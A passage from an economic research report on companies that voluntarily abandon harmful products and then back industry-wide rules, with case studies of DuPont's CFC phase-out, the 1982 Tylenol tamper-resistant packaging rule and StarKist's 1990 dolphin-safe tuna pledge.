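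*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) studies the usual case, in which one standard applies to every firm and the regulator cannot commit in advance to leaving it unchanged. A firm that shows it can do better then faces a tougher standard, which economists call the ratchet effect. In Puller's simulation, a monopolist responds by not innovating, and society gets 83% of the possible benefit from regulation, compared with 98% if the regulator could commit. With two competing firms, society gets 99% even without commitment. Neither firm risks holding back, because the other might innovate and prompt a standard that only the innovator can meet cheaply.

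This works only if the innovator can keep its technology to itself. When four-fifths of any improvement leaks to the competitor, both firms in the simulation stop innovating. Puller warns that such results depend heavily on the numbers he chose, but the direction of the effect makes sense, because a firm has little to gain from a rule that its competitors can meet by copying its technology.

In June 1991, according to Puller, the oil company Unocal showed California's regulator research indicating that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not mentioned. Unocal announced the patent in January 1995, only a year and a half before the standards took effect, and courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that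 infringed the patent. The cost estimate Unocal had given the regulator did not include this fee.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Governments rarely write a rule only because a firm would profit from it. In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costly ones, but company representatives sometimes feared that he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their competition for a day.

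Each group provides something the other lacks. The moral campaigners give politicians a public reason to act, and the firms that stand to profit have money and organisation. Yandle adds that officials, who also look after their own interests, prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A firm that already follows a practice can offer officials such a rule, along with evidence that at least one firm can comply.

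The bootleggers in Yandle's coalition give up nothing and would embarrass the Baptists by appearing next to them. But a company that has publicly stopped selling a harmful product can testify alongside environmental groups, because its sacrifice is evidence of its sincerity, and still expect to profit from the law they both want.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory crude, although by then other economists had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. The theory's breadth is also a weakness, because almost every rule leaves some firm better off than its competitors, so an observer can nearly always find a bootlegger afterwards. A better test is whether the firms that would gain most from a rule are the ones that support it beforehand.

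### Which firms ask for rules

Kennard ran a test of this kind in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) on a bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009. Companies within some industries disagreed about it. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which relied mostly on hydroelectric power, was among the bill's most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter depended on electricity from coal, threatened to move to Mexico.

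Kennard began with a model in which two firms choose quantities, much like A and B, and also found that a firm benefits only if regulation raises its costs by less than half as much as its competitor's. She then collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American companies and counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and backed the bill in public. To estimate how much the bill would hurt a company's competitors, she measured the share of them located in places that used a lot of coal for electricity or, in a second version, in places with coal reserves. Gaps in the data reduced the samples to 531 and 2,722 observations. She also accounted for factors such as a company's size, market share and location.

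Companies whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. Only about 0.8% of companies supported it, and an increase of one standard deviation in competitors' exposure raised the probability of support by roughly half a percentage point, or about 70% of that rate. The link looked weaker in industries with the most imports, where many competitors are not subject to a domestic rule, but this difference was not statistically significant.

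A company's own exposure to coal made no clear difference to its support, which fits the theory poorly because in the model a firm's own costs matter twice as much as its competitor's. Kennard takes this as a sign that support depends on relative costs. Another possibility is that a company's address is only a rough guide to its costs, since much of its production may be elsewhere. Kennard stresses that the results are correlations.

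Kennard's data show who wanted a rule, but not whether anyone's earlier restraint made one more likely. The bill stalled in the Senate the following year. In her account of the Colorado utility Xcel Energy, a rule came first. Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004, found that it burdened older gas plants far more, and joined the campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007.

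The appliance maker Whirlpool is closer to the pattern of restraint followed by a rule. Puller reports that the company invested heavily in more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought regulation could be used "to their competitive advantage". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the models predict the behaviour he described.

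### Does a selfish motive make the rule bad?

A law that a company seeks for profit is sometimes a private favour presented as public protection, but the company's motive alone does not settle whether the law is worth having. In the solvent example, the rule costs customers 410 a year and B 486, while A gains 189, so society loses 707 before counting the damage prevented. The rule is worth having if the solvent does 900 worth of damage but not if it does 500 worth, whatever A's motive.

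A profit motive can make environmental protection possible. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017) models two identical firms that can each pay for a clean technology and then lobby a government that cares mainly about public welfare but also about political donations. One firm may go clean and lobby for a high pollution tax, which takes customers from the other. The tax ends up higher than the damage justifies, but society is still better off if neither firm would have paid for the technology without the chance to lobby for a strict rule. The result does not depend on Baptists, since the model includes no environmental groups. Grey mentions the German company Henkel, which developed a phosphate-free detergent, lobbied for controls on phosphates and gained market share in France and Germany in the 1980s.

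Grey's result depends on the government giving donations little weight, which he thinks is true of many modern economies. The result is about whether protection happens, but a self-interested firm also cares about the details of the rule. A would prefer a much harsher rule than the one in the table. If the law raised B's cost to 62.5, B would close, the price would reach 62.5, and A would earn 1,406. Customers would lose another 309 a year, and the rivers would be no cleaner, because the milder rule would already have ended the pollution.

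Officials sometimes recognize that a firm can profit from a rule on its rivals. Puller notes that when the US Department of Energy considered efficiency standards for refrigerators in 1998, it worried that setting them at the level the more efficient manufacturer could achieve might raise antitrust problems.

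## Why substitutes matter

The solvent maker in the example above could switch to a cleaner process whenever it chose. DuPont could not do that with its main refrigerant in March 1988, yet governments agreed two years later to phase out CFCs completely. This counts against the view that a company's restraint becomes law only where a substitute is ready.

A substitute can be "ready" in three senses. Chemists may have identified a compound or method that ought to work. A manufacturer may be able to produce it at scale, at a known cost and with the safety tests finished. Customers may have accepted it, which often means redesigning their own products and machines around it. Decades can pass after a substitute is identified without anyone producing or accepting it.

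### A substitute that nobody would buy

The earliest patents on the chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators date from the 1930s (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). Chemists looked for replacements among close relatives of CFCs because these would behave similarly in existing equipment. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with a hydrogen atom gives HCFC-22, one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These break down sooner in the air, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine.

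DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes for CFCs in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers gave up this research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

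Later price forecasts were no lower. In 1987 a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Maxwell and Briscoe cite an industry projection of five to ten times. Such forecasts are often wrong, and more often too high than too low. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) checked 25 environmental and safety rules and found that officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6. But the overestimates often arose because the rules reduced pollution by less than planned, so a lower total cost does not prove that the technology became cheaper.

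A substitute that cost ten times as much as CFCs would have mattered little to people who bought refrigerators. Suppose a refrigerator contains a kilogram of CFCs, in its cooling circuit and insulation, at $1.50. The substitute adds $13.50 to an appliance that costs hundreds of dollars. If every manufacturer has to pay that, hardly anybody notices. But a manufacturer with a free choice has no reason to pay $15 instead of $1.50, because its customers cannot tell the difference. So a substitute that was impossible to sell could become easy to sell once a rule required every manufacturer to give up CFCs.

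### What DuPont still had to do in 1988

In October 1988, C. A. McCain of DuPont told a United Nations workshop in The Hague why the key alternatives were still years away (UNEP, *Executive Summaries of the Presentations*, 1988). DuPont had identified a handful of promising chemicals, but it was still choosing among several ways of making each one and expected to continue through 1990. The shortage of large quantities had delayed everything, because customers could not get enough of the refrigerants to test them.

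DuPont had therefore just approved a plant costing more than $25 million to make HFC-134a, its candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners. The plant was due to start up by 1990, two years earlier than first planned. Early toxicity results were expected only shortly before it opened, and final results in 1992 or 1993. McCain called this a significant financial risk.

Customers would then need another three to five years to convert their factories. They worried about how long machines would last with new lubricating oils and how efficiently they would run. One engineer at the workshop estimated that large heat pumps lost 10% to 15% of their efficiency when HFC-134a replaced CFC-12. McCain expected customers' testing, more than toxicity, to limit how quickly the new chemicals caught on. He estimated that DuPont would invest more than $1 billion in the United States alone.

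So when DuPont acted, most of its substitutes had been identified but could not yet be produced in bulk. The main exception was HCFC-22, which factories already made at that scale, but its pressure was too high for many machines designed for CFC-12.

Once the industry was committed, the expected dates for substitutes moved up quickly. Falkner writes that in 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. Most of the world's major producers shared the cost of toxicity tests, which could involve twenty or more studies per chemical, and hoped to finish in five years instead of six or seven. Carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, although it was not yet in commercial production and regulators had not finished approving it. Andersen and colleagues credit that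 promise with giving chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it.

### Customers who went elsewhere

Electronics companies, which cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, did not wait for chemicals resembling the old ones, although DuPont's plan assumed that customers would. CFC-113 had looked like the hardest CFC to replace, and American military specifications required it. But in January 1988, two months before DuPont's announcement, the telephone company AT&T presented a water-based cleaning method that it said worked as well. Other firms changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that the company preferred "moving at our own pace".

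According to Falkner, electronics firms moved away from the solvent CFC-113 quickly because it was a tiny part of the cost of a computer and was not in the finished product, and because the firms were used to changing their processes and had no close ties to chemical suppliers. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration companies, which worked closely with the chemical producers, waited for them. The refrigeration industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

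Even in refrigeration, there were alternatives to DuPont's kind of substitute. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which are cheap and flammable. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs took over only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting substances. Other technologies, better containment and doing without account for the rest. Some of these researchers organised the transition and are proud of it, so their estimate may be biased, but the evidence from electronics and aerosols is consistent with it. Anyone who relied on DuPont in 1988 to judge whether substitutes were ready would have missed most of the solution.

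DuPont's own substitutes were also temporary. It had planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it warned Congress not to assume that other technologies could do the job. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway that year, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. Elsewhere, HCFCs are still used in old equipment. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that developing countries' HCFC limit is now 67.5% below the baseline, with a full phase-out due around the end of the decade (EIA, 2025). Outside China, servicing existing cooling equipment accounted for almost 94% of these countries' HCFC consumption in 2024. HFCs, another group of substitutes, are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down too, under an amendment that entered into force in January 2019, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's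 *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### Did the treaty follow the innovation or cause it?

Economists have a theoretical reason to suspect that the substitutes came first. In a model by Scott Barrett, each country pays for its own pollution cuts while all countries share the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Large groups of countries stick to an agreement only if cuts are cheap, and then they would have made most of them anyway. The Montreal Protocol became the standard example of such an agreement.

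Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 molecules experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 others) in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Very few dated from before 1987, and their number was not growing in those years.

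The substitutes could have appeared in more patents and articles after 1987 because chemical research was growing in general. To account for this, Dugoua compared them with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion. She used the 28 pollutants whose earlier trend was closest to that of the substitutes. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400%. For articles, the increase was more than 500%.

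Those figures count some patents more than once, because about 40% of the patents name more than one molecule. Dugoua also treated all 14 molecules as a single group and compared it with a weighted blend of pollutants that had followed the same path before the treaty. This gave 84 extra patents (about 135%) and 49 extra articles (about 177%) a year. These lower figures are safer, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

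She also looked for signs that companies had invented substitutes earlier and kept them secret. Once the treaty created a market, a company with a hidden invention would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did. Monthly patent counts rose gradually after September 1987, with no such burst. Of the 566 firms that patented in this field after 1987, 87% had never done so before. But within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on parts of the technology.

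It is harder to say how much of the increase the treaty itself caused. Dugoua's "after" period begins in 1988, so it includes the Ozone Trends Panel's report, DuPont's announcement and the later amendments. DuPont says it restarted its research in 1986, a year before the treaty, and accelerated it after its own decision in March 1988. Dugoua's results are good evidence that most of the inventing came after governments and producers had begun to commit themselves, but they cannot separate the effect of the treaty from that of DuPont's phase-out.

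Falkner puts more weight on companies' choices of technology. For example, European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons within two years of the 1987 treaty's signing, and in his account this allowed governments to consider tougher limits in 1990. This is compatible with Dugoua's conclusion, which argues that the rules and the technology developed together. The treaty required a 50% cut, much of which companies could achieve by recycling and using less. Because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join, firms believed it would last and invested in the harder cuts. That lowered the expected cost of a complete ban, which governments then accepted in 1990 and 1992.

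### Where the substitutes are poor

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil before planting, destroys ozone. The treaty's members added it in 1992. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. No single replacement was good enough, so farmers often had to combine several methods to get the same result.

The parties dealt with this through exemptions for critical uses. Each year a government can request an amount of methyl bromide for a particular crop or purpose. A committee of experts checks whether a workable and affordable alternative exists and can recommend a smaller amount, and then the parties decide. According to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, governments requested 18,700 tonnes for 2005 in more than 140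 applications. Requests fell to 4,044 tonnes for 2010 and 484 for 2014, then rose to 917 for 2015, the year of the developing countries' deadline.

Only one request to use methyl bromide remained for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Canada had asked for about 5.3 tonnes for strawberry plants there every year from 2014 to 2021, with no progress. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol granted the 2025 amount and noted Canada's promise not to apply for 2026. The decline in requests probably overstates how many farmers changed their methods, because some used up old stocks, and TEAP thinks roughly 1,000 tonnes of unreported stock may remain. Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments were exempt from the start.

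Methyl bromide was regulated even though its substitutes were poor, but their shortcomings let more use continue under the rule and delayed full compliance by twenty years for the most difficult crop.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Substitute | Who owned it | Extra cost | Stage when the firm acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1988 | HCFCs and HFCs | DuPont and a few large competitors | Expected to be 3 to 10 times the price of CFCs | Identified; only a few produced in bulk |
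| Tylenol, 1982 | Tamper-resistant packaging | No single firm | A few cents a bottle | Producible at scale |
| StarKist, 1990 | Tuna caught without encircling dolphins | Nobody; any canner could buy it | A few cents a can | Already on sale |
| 3M, 2000 | Related chemicals with shorter carbon chains | 3M; competitors sold alternatives of their own | No reliable figure | Identified; still in development |
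| Liggett, 1996 | None; it kept selling cigarettes | – | – | Not applicable |

Who owns the substitute affects who wants the rule. Johnson & Johnson and StarKist could not expect to profit from selling the substitute to competitors, but those competitors could comply cheaply and so had little reason to fight a rule. DuPont had more to gain from a rule because it could expect to sell its substitutes to competitors.

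A ready substitute makes a rule easier to get. The rule came within one month in the Tylenol case and within seven months in the StarKist case, but took more than two years in the DuPont case. The five cases in this report were chosen because a rule followed, so they cannot establish a pattern. Governments can also make a rule without a ready substitute. They banned CFCs before most of the substitutes were in production, and methyl bromide before farmers had a good substitute. The CFC substitutes became ready partly because of the rule, since only a rule could create customers for a more expensive chemical.

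Officials needed some reason to believe that substitutes would exist by the deadline. When President Bush committed the United States in 1989 to ending CFC use by 2000, he added the condition "provided that safe substitutes are available". By then, DuPont was building a plant to make one.

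## Tylenol: a public shock and a rule within weeks

Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Tylenol, faced an easier technical problem in the autumn of 1982 than DuPont did in 1988, because suppliers already sold the seals that would have protected its bottles. Thirty-seven days after the first deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered makers of medicines sold without a prescription to use such packaging.

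### From the first deaths to the rule

On 29 September 1982, people around Chicago began to collapse minutes after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules. Seven died, including a twelve-year-old girl and three members of one family. Someone had put cyanide in the capsules and returned the bottles to shop shelves. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, so an accident during manufacture was very unlikely. McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol, recalled one production lot nationwide on 30 September and another on 1 October, and withdrew all Extra-Strength capsules in the Chicago area.

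Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, favoured a national recall. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, Fortune, 1982) reports that the FBI and the FDA advised against it when Burke met them in Washington on 4 October. The FBI did not want the killer to feel that he was winning, and the FDA thought a recall might cause more anxiety than it relieved. That evening the FDA heard that a man in Oroville, California, had fallen ill after taking Tylenol capsules, which turned out to contain strychnine. The FDA agreed to the recall on 5 October, and the company called back every Tylenol capsule in the country, about 31 million bottles.

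By then officials had begun working on packaging. FDA commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes described their steps to a House subcommittee on 15 October, in testimony that the Alaska State Legislature's *Committee Report* (1983) reprints with the full text of the rule. On 3 October Hayes had suggested that the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of over-the-counter drugs, set up a task force. On 4 October Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance requiring sealed containers. On 5 October, the day of the national recall, Health and Human Services Secretary Richard Schweiker told the FDA to start drafting a regulation immediately.

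A committee of industry experts worked on a standard with the FDA on 7 and 11 October. The association's board endorsed it on 14 October, the day before the House hearing. *Poison on the Shelves* (HeinOnline) reports that members of Congress criticised the FDA for never having considered the danger, and that the drug industry itself asked for federal action. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 5 November. Johnson & Johnson unveiled Tylenol's new sealed packaging on 11 November, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

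In 1983 Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which made tampering with consumer products a federal crime (Pharmacy Times, *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering*, 2022). The Act punishes people who tamper with products but places no requirements on drug companies, so it is not an industry-wide rule in the sense used here. The first person convicted under it, Stella Nickell, had put cyanide in capsules of a different painkiller, Excedrin.

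### What the rule required

The rule covered almost all over-the-counter drugs, except products for the skin, toothpastes and insulin. It also covered mouthwashes and a few other cosmetics, and a companion rule covered contact lens solutions. Each package needed a barrier or indicator that, if broken or missing, would give shoppers "visible evidence" of tampering. The barrier had to have a distinctive design, so that a poisoner could not replace it with plain tape. A label also had to tell shoppers what to look for. The FDA had learned from incidents with eye products, which already had to have seals, that a seal may not protect people who do not know it should be there.

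The FDA listed eleven kinds of packaging that could meet the standard, including blister packs, shrink bands and foil under the cap, and left the choice to manufacturers. Capsules and liquids packaged from 7 February 1983 had to comply, and tablets, which are harder to poison without leaving a trace, followed on 5 May. Shops could not sell stock in unprotected packages after 6 February 1984.

To move this fast, the FDA skipped the usual step of publishing a proposal for comment and took comments afterwards. It also overrode any state or local packaging law that differed from its own. It argued that differing local standards would raise prices and leave manufacturers competing for the same few sealing machines.

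The FDA expected the rule to affect about 2 billion packages a year at a cost of 1 to 2 cents each, or $20 million to $40 million a year. It thought 10% to 30% of packages already had suitable protection and that manufacturers would probably convert most of the rest even without a rule. The Proprietary Association expected customers to pay 2 to 10 cents more per package.

In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, Hamm (1983) checked such forecasts by sending questionnaires to 56 drug companies and 82 packaging suppliers. The drug companies reported that their costs per package had risen by much less than the prices their customers were paying. Prices may also have risen for other reasons, but the companies seem to have had little trouble passing on the cost. Hamm also criticized the rule because it didn't require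 anyone to test whether a shopper would notice a broken seal, whereas childproof caps had to pass a test with set measurements.

### What the crisis cost

Published figures for the cost of the recall range from $100 million to $240 million. Moore reported the company's estimate of $100 million before tax, most of it for buying back the bottles and shipping them to disposal sites. EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*, a reference article, gives $240 million without a breakdown.

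Johnson & Johnson's earnings allow a rough check. Its third-quarter profit fell from 78 cents a share in 1981 to 51 cents in 1982. With roughly 175 million shares and a 46% federal tax rate on profits, a charge of $100 million would have cost about 31 cents a share, and one of $240 million about 74 cents. The 27-cent drop fits the lower figure. The higher one may be wrong, or it may include later expenses, such as new packaging, advertising and the $2.50 coupons the company gave customers. EBSCO puts the cost of tougher packaging laws at about $6 billion a year, which would be $3 for each package the FDA counted.

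The recall was a smaller sacrifice than the number of bottles suggests. Sales of Tylenol products initially dropped by 80%, and the FDA was telling people not to take the capsules, so few of the recalled bottles would have sold that October. Burke also told Moore that the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. He wanted to save the brand, which brought in an estimated 7% of Johnson & Johnson's sales and 15% to 20% of its profits.

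Economists have tried to measure the damage to the brand with event studies, which estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market and attribute any difference from that to the news. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of the poisonings and the losses shared by other painkiller makers could explain. He took this as support for the theory that a brand name works like a deposit. Customers pay extra for a brand they trust, and the company forfeits that extra income if they stop trusting it, even if the company did nothing wrong.

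*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) estimates that Johnson & Johnson's market value fell by about 29%, or $2.31 billion. Moore reported that the share price fell by only seven points from just over 46, about 15%, and then recovered slightly. Stock prices in general rose strongly that autumn, so much of the estimated loss probably consists of gains the company missed.

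Dowdell and colleagues also studied 28 other pharmaceutical companies, which lost an average of $310 million each, or $8.68 billion together. These losses came around the proceedings on the packaging rule, not around the murders. At face value, the murders hurt Johnson & Johnson and the rule hurt the other companies, which is what a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want.

But the competitors' losses are far too large for sealing bottles to explain. A 1986 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, gives the industry's own estimate of its spending on tamper-resistant packaging as between half a billion and one billion dollars. If the companies had expected the rule to cost them billions, they would hardly have asked for it. Investors may have feared that the public would stop trusting all medicines, or that more regulation would follow. Other news about drug companies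 could also have moved their shares in the same weeks, and a study in which every company faces the same event at the same time cannot easily separate these causes.

### The recall or the murders?

The order of events weakens the case that the recall led to the rule. Hayes approached the trade association two days before the recall, Cook County acted the day before it, and Schweiker ordered the drafting of the rule on the day of the recall. The company's earlier, smaller recalls removed suspect lots but did not address packaging. Its sealed bottle came six days after the rule.

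The recall did not shape the content of the rule either, because a recall removes a product and the rule let companies keep selling theirs in a different package. The FDA also did not adopt Johnson & Johnson's design, which combined a glued box, a plastic band around the neck of the bottle and foil under the cap. The rule required only one of the protections it listed. The industry as a whole had much more influence. The FDA adopted the trade association's central idea, a barrier or indicator that leaves visible evidence of tampering, and its proposal for a label. Johnson & Johnson took part in the association's work, but so did its competitors.

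The FDA justified the 1982 rule by citing the seven people killed in Chicago and later tampering with other products, and it gave the same explanation again (FDA, 1994). It did not credit the recall in either account. In 1982 it praised the industry's voluntary efforts but said that a danger this serious called for a binding regulation.

The FDA would almost certainly have acted even if Johnson & Johnson had refused to recall anything. In 1972 it had required sealed containers for eye products because shoppers were opening the containers in stores and putting them back, and it cited no company's example then. In October 1982, members of Congress were promising bills and local governments were writing ordinances, and a refusal to recall suspect capsules would have made them angrier.

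Industry cooperation probably did affect how quickly the rule came and how flexible it was. The FDA had a workable standard within two weeks because the manufacturers' experts helped to write it. Manufacturers had reason to help because they feared a collapse in public confidence and a different packaging law in every city. In its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), dated 3 November, Johnson & Johnson wrote that a uniform federal regulation was "necessary to restore consumer confidence" and would give manufacturers a rational framework for selling nationwide. Schweiker's department announced the rule the next day, so the letter shows what the company wanted but cannot have changed the outcome.

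Some writers credit the market. *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that companies sealed their products to compete with Johnson & Johnson, well before the FDA required it. The FDA's forecast that most manufacturers would convert anyway partly supports this. But the article wrongly dates the requirement to 1989. It says nearly every drug company was using protective packaging by 1986, when the rule had already been in force for three years.

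### 1986: the company gives up capsules

In February 1986 a woman in Westchester County, New York, died after taking a Tylenol capsule containing cyanide. This time Johnson & Johnson stopped selling over-the-counter capsules and replaced them with caplets, the capsule-shaped solid tablets it had introduced in 1984. This was closer to DuPont's self-restraint than the 1982 recall had been, because the company permanently gave up a legal and profitable product without any official ordering it to. In 1982 an Extra-Strength capsule sold for about a penny more than a tablet, and an analyst told Moore that capsules accounted for much of the growth in the painkiller market.

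Johnson & Johnson's competitors had less reason to stop selling capsules. Mitchell found that, of the poisonings after 1982, only those involving Tylenol in 1986 caused significant stock-market losses. He attributed this to the other poisoned brands having much less reputation to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported that experts expected competitors to pursue Tylenol's customers more aggressively than in 1982, when the poisonings had caught them off guard. Still, by the end of 1986 many other over-the-counter drugs had also changed from capsules to solid pills.

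No rule ever forced the remaining companies to follow. The FDA amended its packaging requirements in 1989 but still allowed unsealed capsules in packages with at least two protective features, according to *FDA "Tamper-Evident" OTC Packaging Proposal Would Require All Hard-Shell Caps*, an article in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet about the agency's 1994 proposal for a stricter rule. The final rule, FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), required manufacturers to seal the two halves of hard capsules by November 1999. By then the industry's main trade association, whose members sold more than 90% of over-the-counter drugs, supported mandatory sealing, while small manufacturers worried about the cost, according to Packaging World. That split is consistent with the rule burdening small companies more than large ones.

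Johnson & Johnson made its decision three years before the first of these changes, but the FDA did not copy it, and another death is again a simpler explanation for why the agency returned to the subject. Officials also had little reason to ban capsules, which some people preferred, if sealing could make them safer. Companies can still sell sealed capsules without a prescription.

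## StarKist: competitors follow within hours and a law fixes the label

In April 1990, StarKist promised to give up tuna caught by encircling dolphins. Its two main competitors made the same promise within hours, whereas some of Johnson & Johnson's competitors had gone on selling capsules after it gave them up in 1986. Congress passed a tuna labelling law before the end of 1990.

### Why tuna boats encircled dolphins

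In the eastern tropical Pacific, from Mexico to Peru and far out to sea, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath schools of dolphins. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) explains that oxygen-poor water keeps the tuna near the surface there, and that tuna and dolphins may be safer from predators together. Dolphins are easy to find because they surface to breathe and flocks of seabirds follow them. From the late 1950s, crews used speedboats to herd the dolphins and surrounded them with a purse seine, a net up to two kilometres long. The tuna stayed with the dolphins, and the crew pulled the bottom of the net shut.

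Dolphins that became tangled in the net drowned, sometimes hundreds in one haul. Crews wanted to get dolphins out, if only because removing tangled ones took time. In 1959 an American captain began reversing his boat with the net partly hauled in, which pulled the far edge under water and let dolphins escape over it. In 1971 two other captains fitted that part of the net with finer mesh. By 1975 crews were freeing about 95% of the dolphins by reversing, but they encircled so many that the American fleet still killed 166,600 that year, according to Schoell's (1999) history of San Diego's tuna boats.

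Estimated dolphin deaths peaked at 550,000 in 1961, fell to about 20,000 by 1980 and rose again to 133,000 in 1986. By then most of the boats were foreign. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 had led to annual limits on how many dolphins American boats could kill, and many owners registered their boats in other countries to avoid the limits. In 1989 foreign boats made up 94 of the 123 large vessels that fished this way and caused about 88% of the deaths, according to the National Research Council's *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992).

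### The boycott and the pledge

In 1987 Sam LaBudde, who worked with the environmental group Earth Island Institute, got a job on a Panamanian tuna boat and secretly filmed dolphins dying in its nets, and American television showed the film. On 11 April 1988 a coalition of environmental groups called for a boycott of canned tuna, according to *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990*, an entry in the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Demonstrators focused on the food company Heinz because it owned StarKist, the world's largest tuna canner.

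StarKist's first response was cheap. In September 1989, days before a protest at Heinz's annual meeting, StarKist offered to fund research into signals that could guide dolphins out of nets, but would not say how much it would spend. A campaigner called the offer "a public relations scam", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Star-Kist to Fund Research to Lower Dolphin Killings*.

On 12 April 1990, Heinz's president, Anthony O'Reilly, announced that StarKist would no longer buy any tuna caught in association with dolphins. He thought this might add "a couple or more cents" to the price of a can and hoped higher sales would offset some of the cost. Bumble Bee and Van Camp, which sold Chicken of the Sea, followed a few hours later, as the Roanoke Times reported in *3 Tuna Canners Go Dolphin-Free* (1990).

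The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates Heinz's announcement to 22 April, but newspapers had already reported it on Friday, 13 April. The database may have confused the announcement with the start of Earth Island's own label, which Earth Island counts from Earth Day, 22 April, according to *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna* (Phillips, 2015). The database also dates the law to 8 November, but *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act Signed* (Garcia) gives the correct date, 28 November 1990.

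### Three buyers and a hundred boats

The competitors could follow so quickly because they bought their fish from others. Until the mid-1970s, American tuna companies owned fleets or signed long contracts with boat owners. As more countries began fishing for tuna, the companies sold their boats and bought from the lowest bidder, so by 1990 they could change suppliers easily. The Deseret News reported that Van Camp had only a "few existing contract vessels" to send elsewhere. Bumble Bee said it would carry out "its plan", which suggests that it already had one.

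Boat owners bore much more of the cost. August Felando, the head of the American Tunaboat Association, said, "Basically, we have now lost our market." The three companies' shares of that market add up to about 72% in figures from 1987. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service cites a congressional committee's figure of 84% and concludes that the companies' action decided the outcome for the whole market. Even at the lower figure, a boat that encircled dolphins lost most of its American market in one day.

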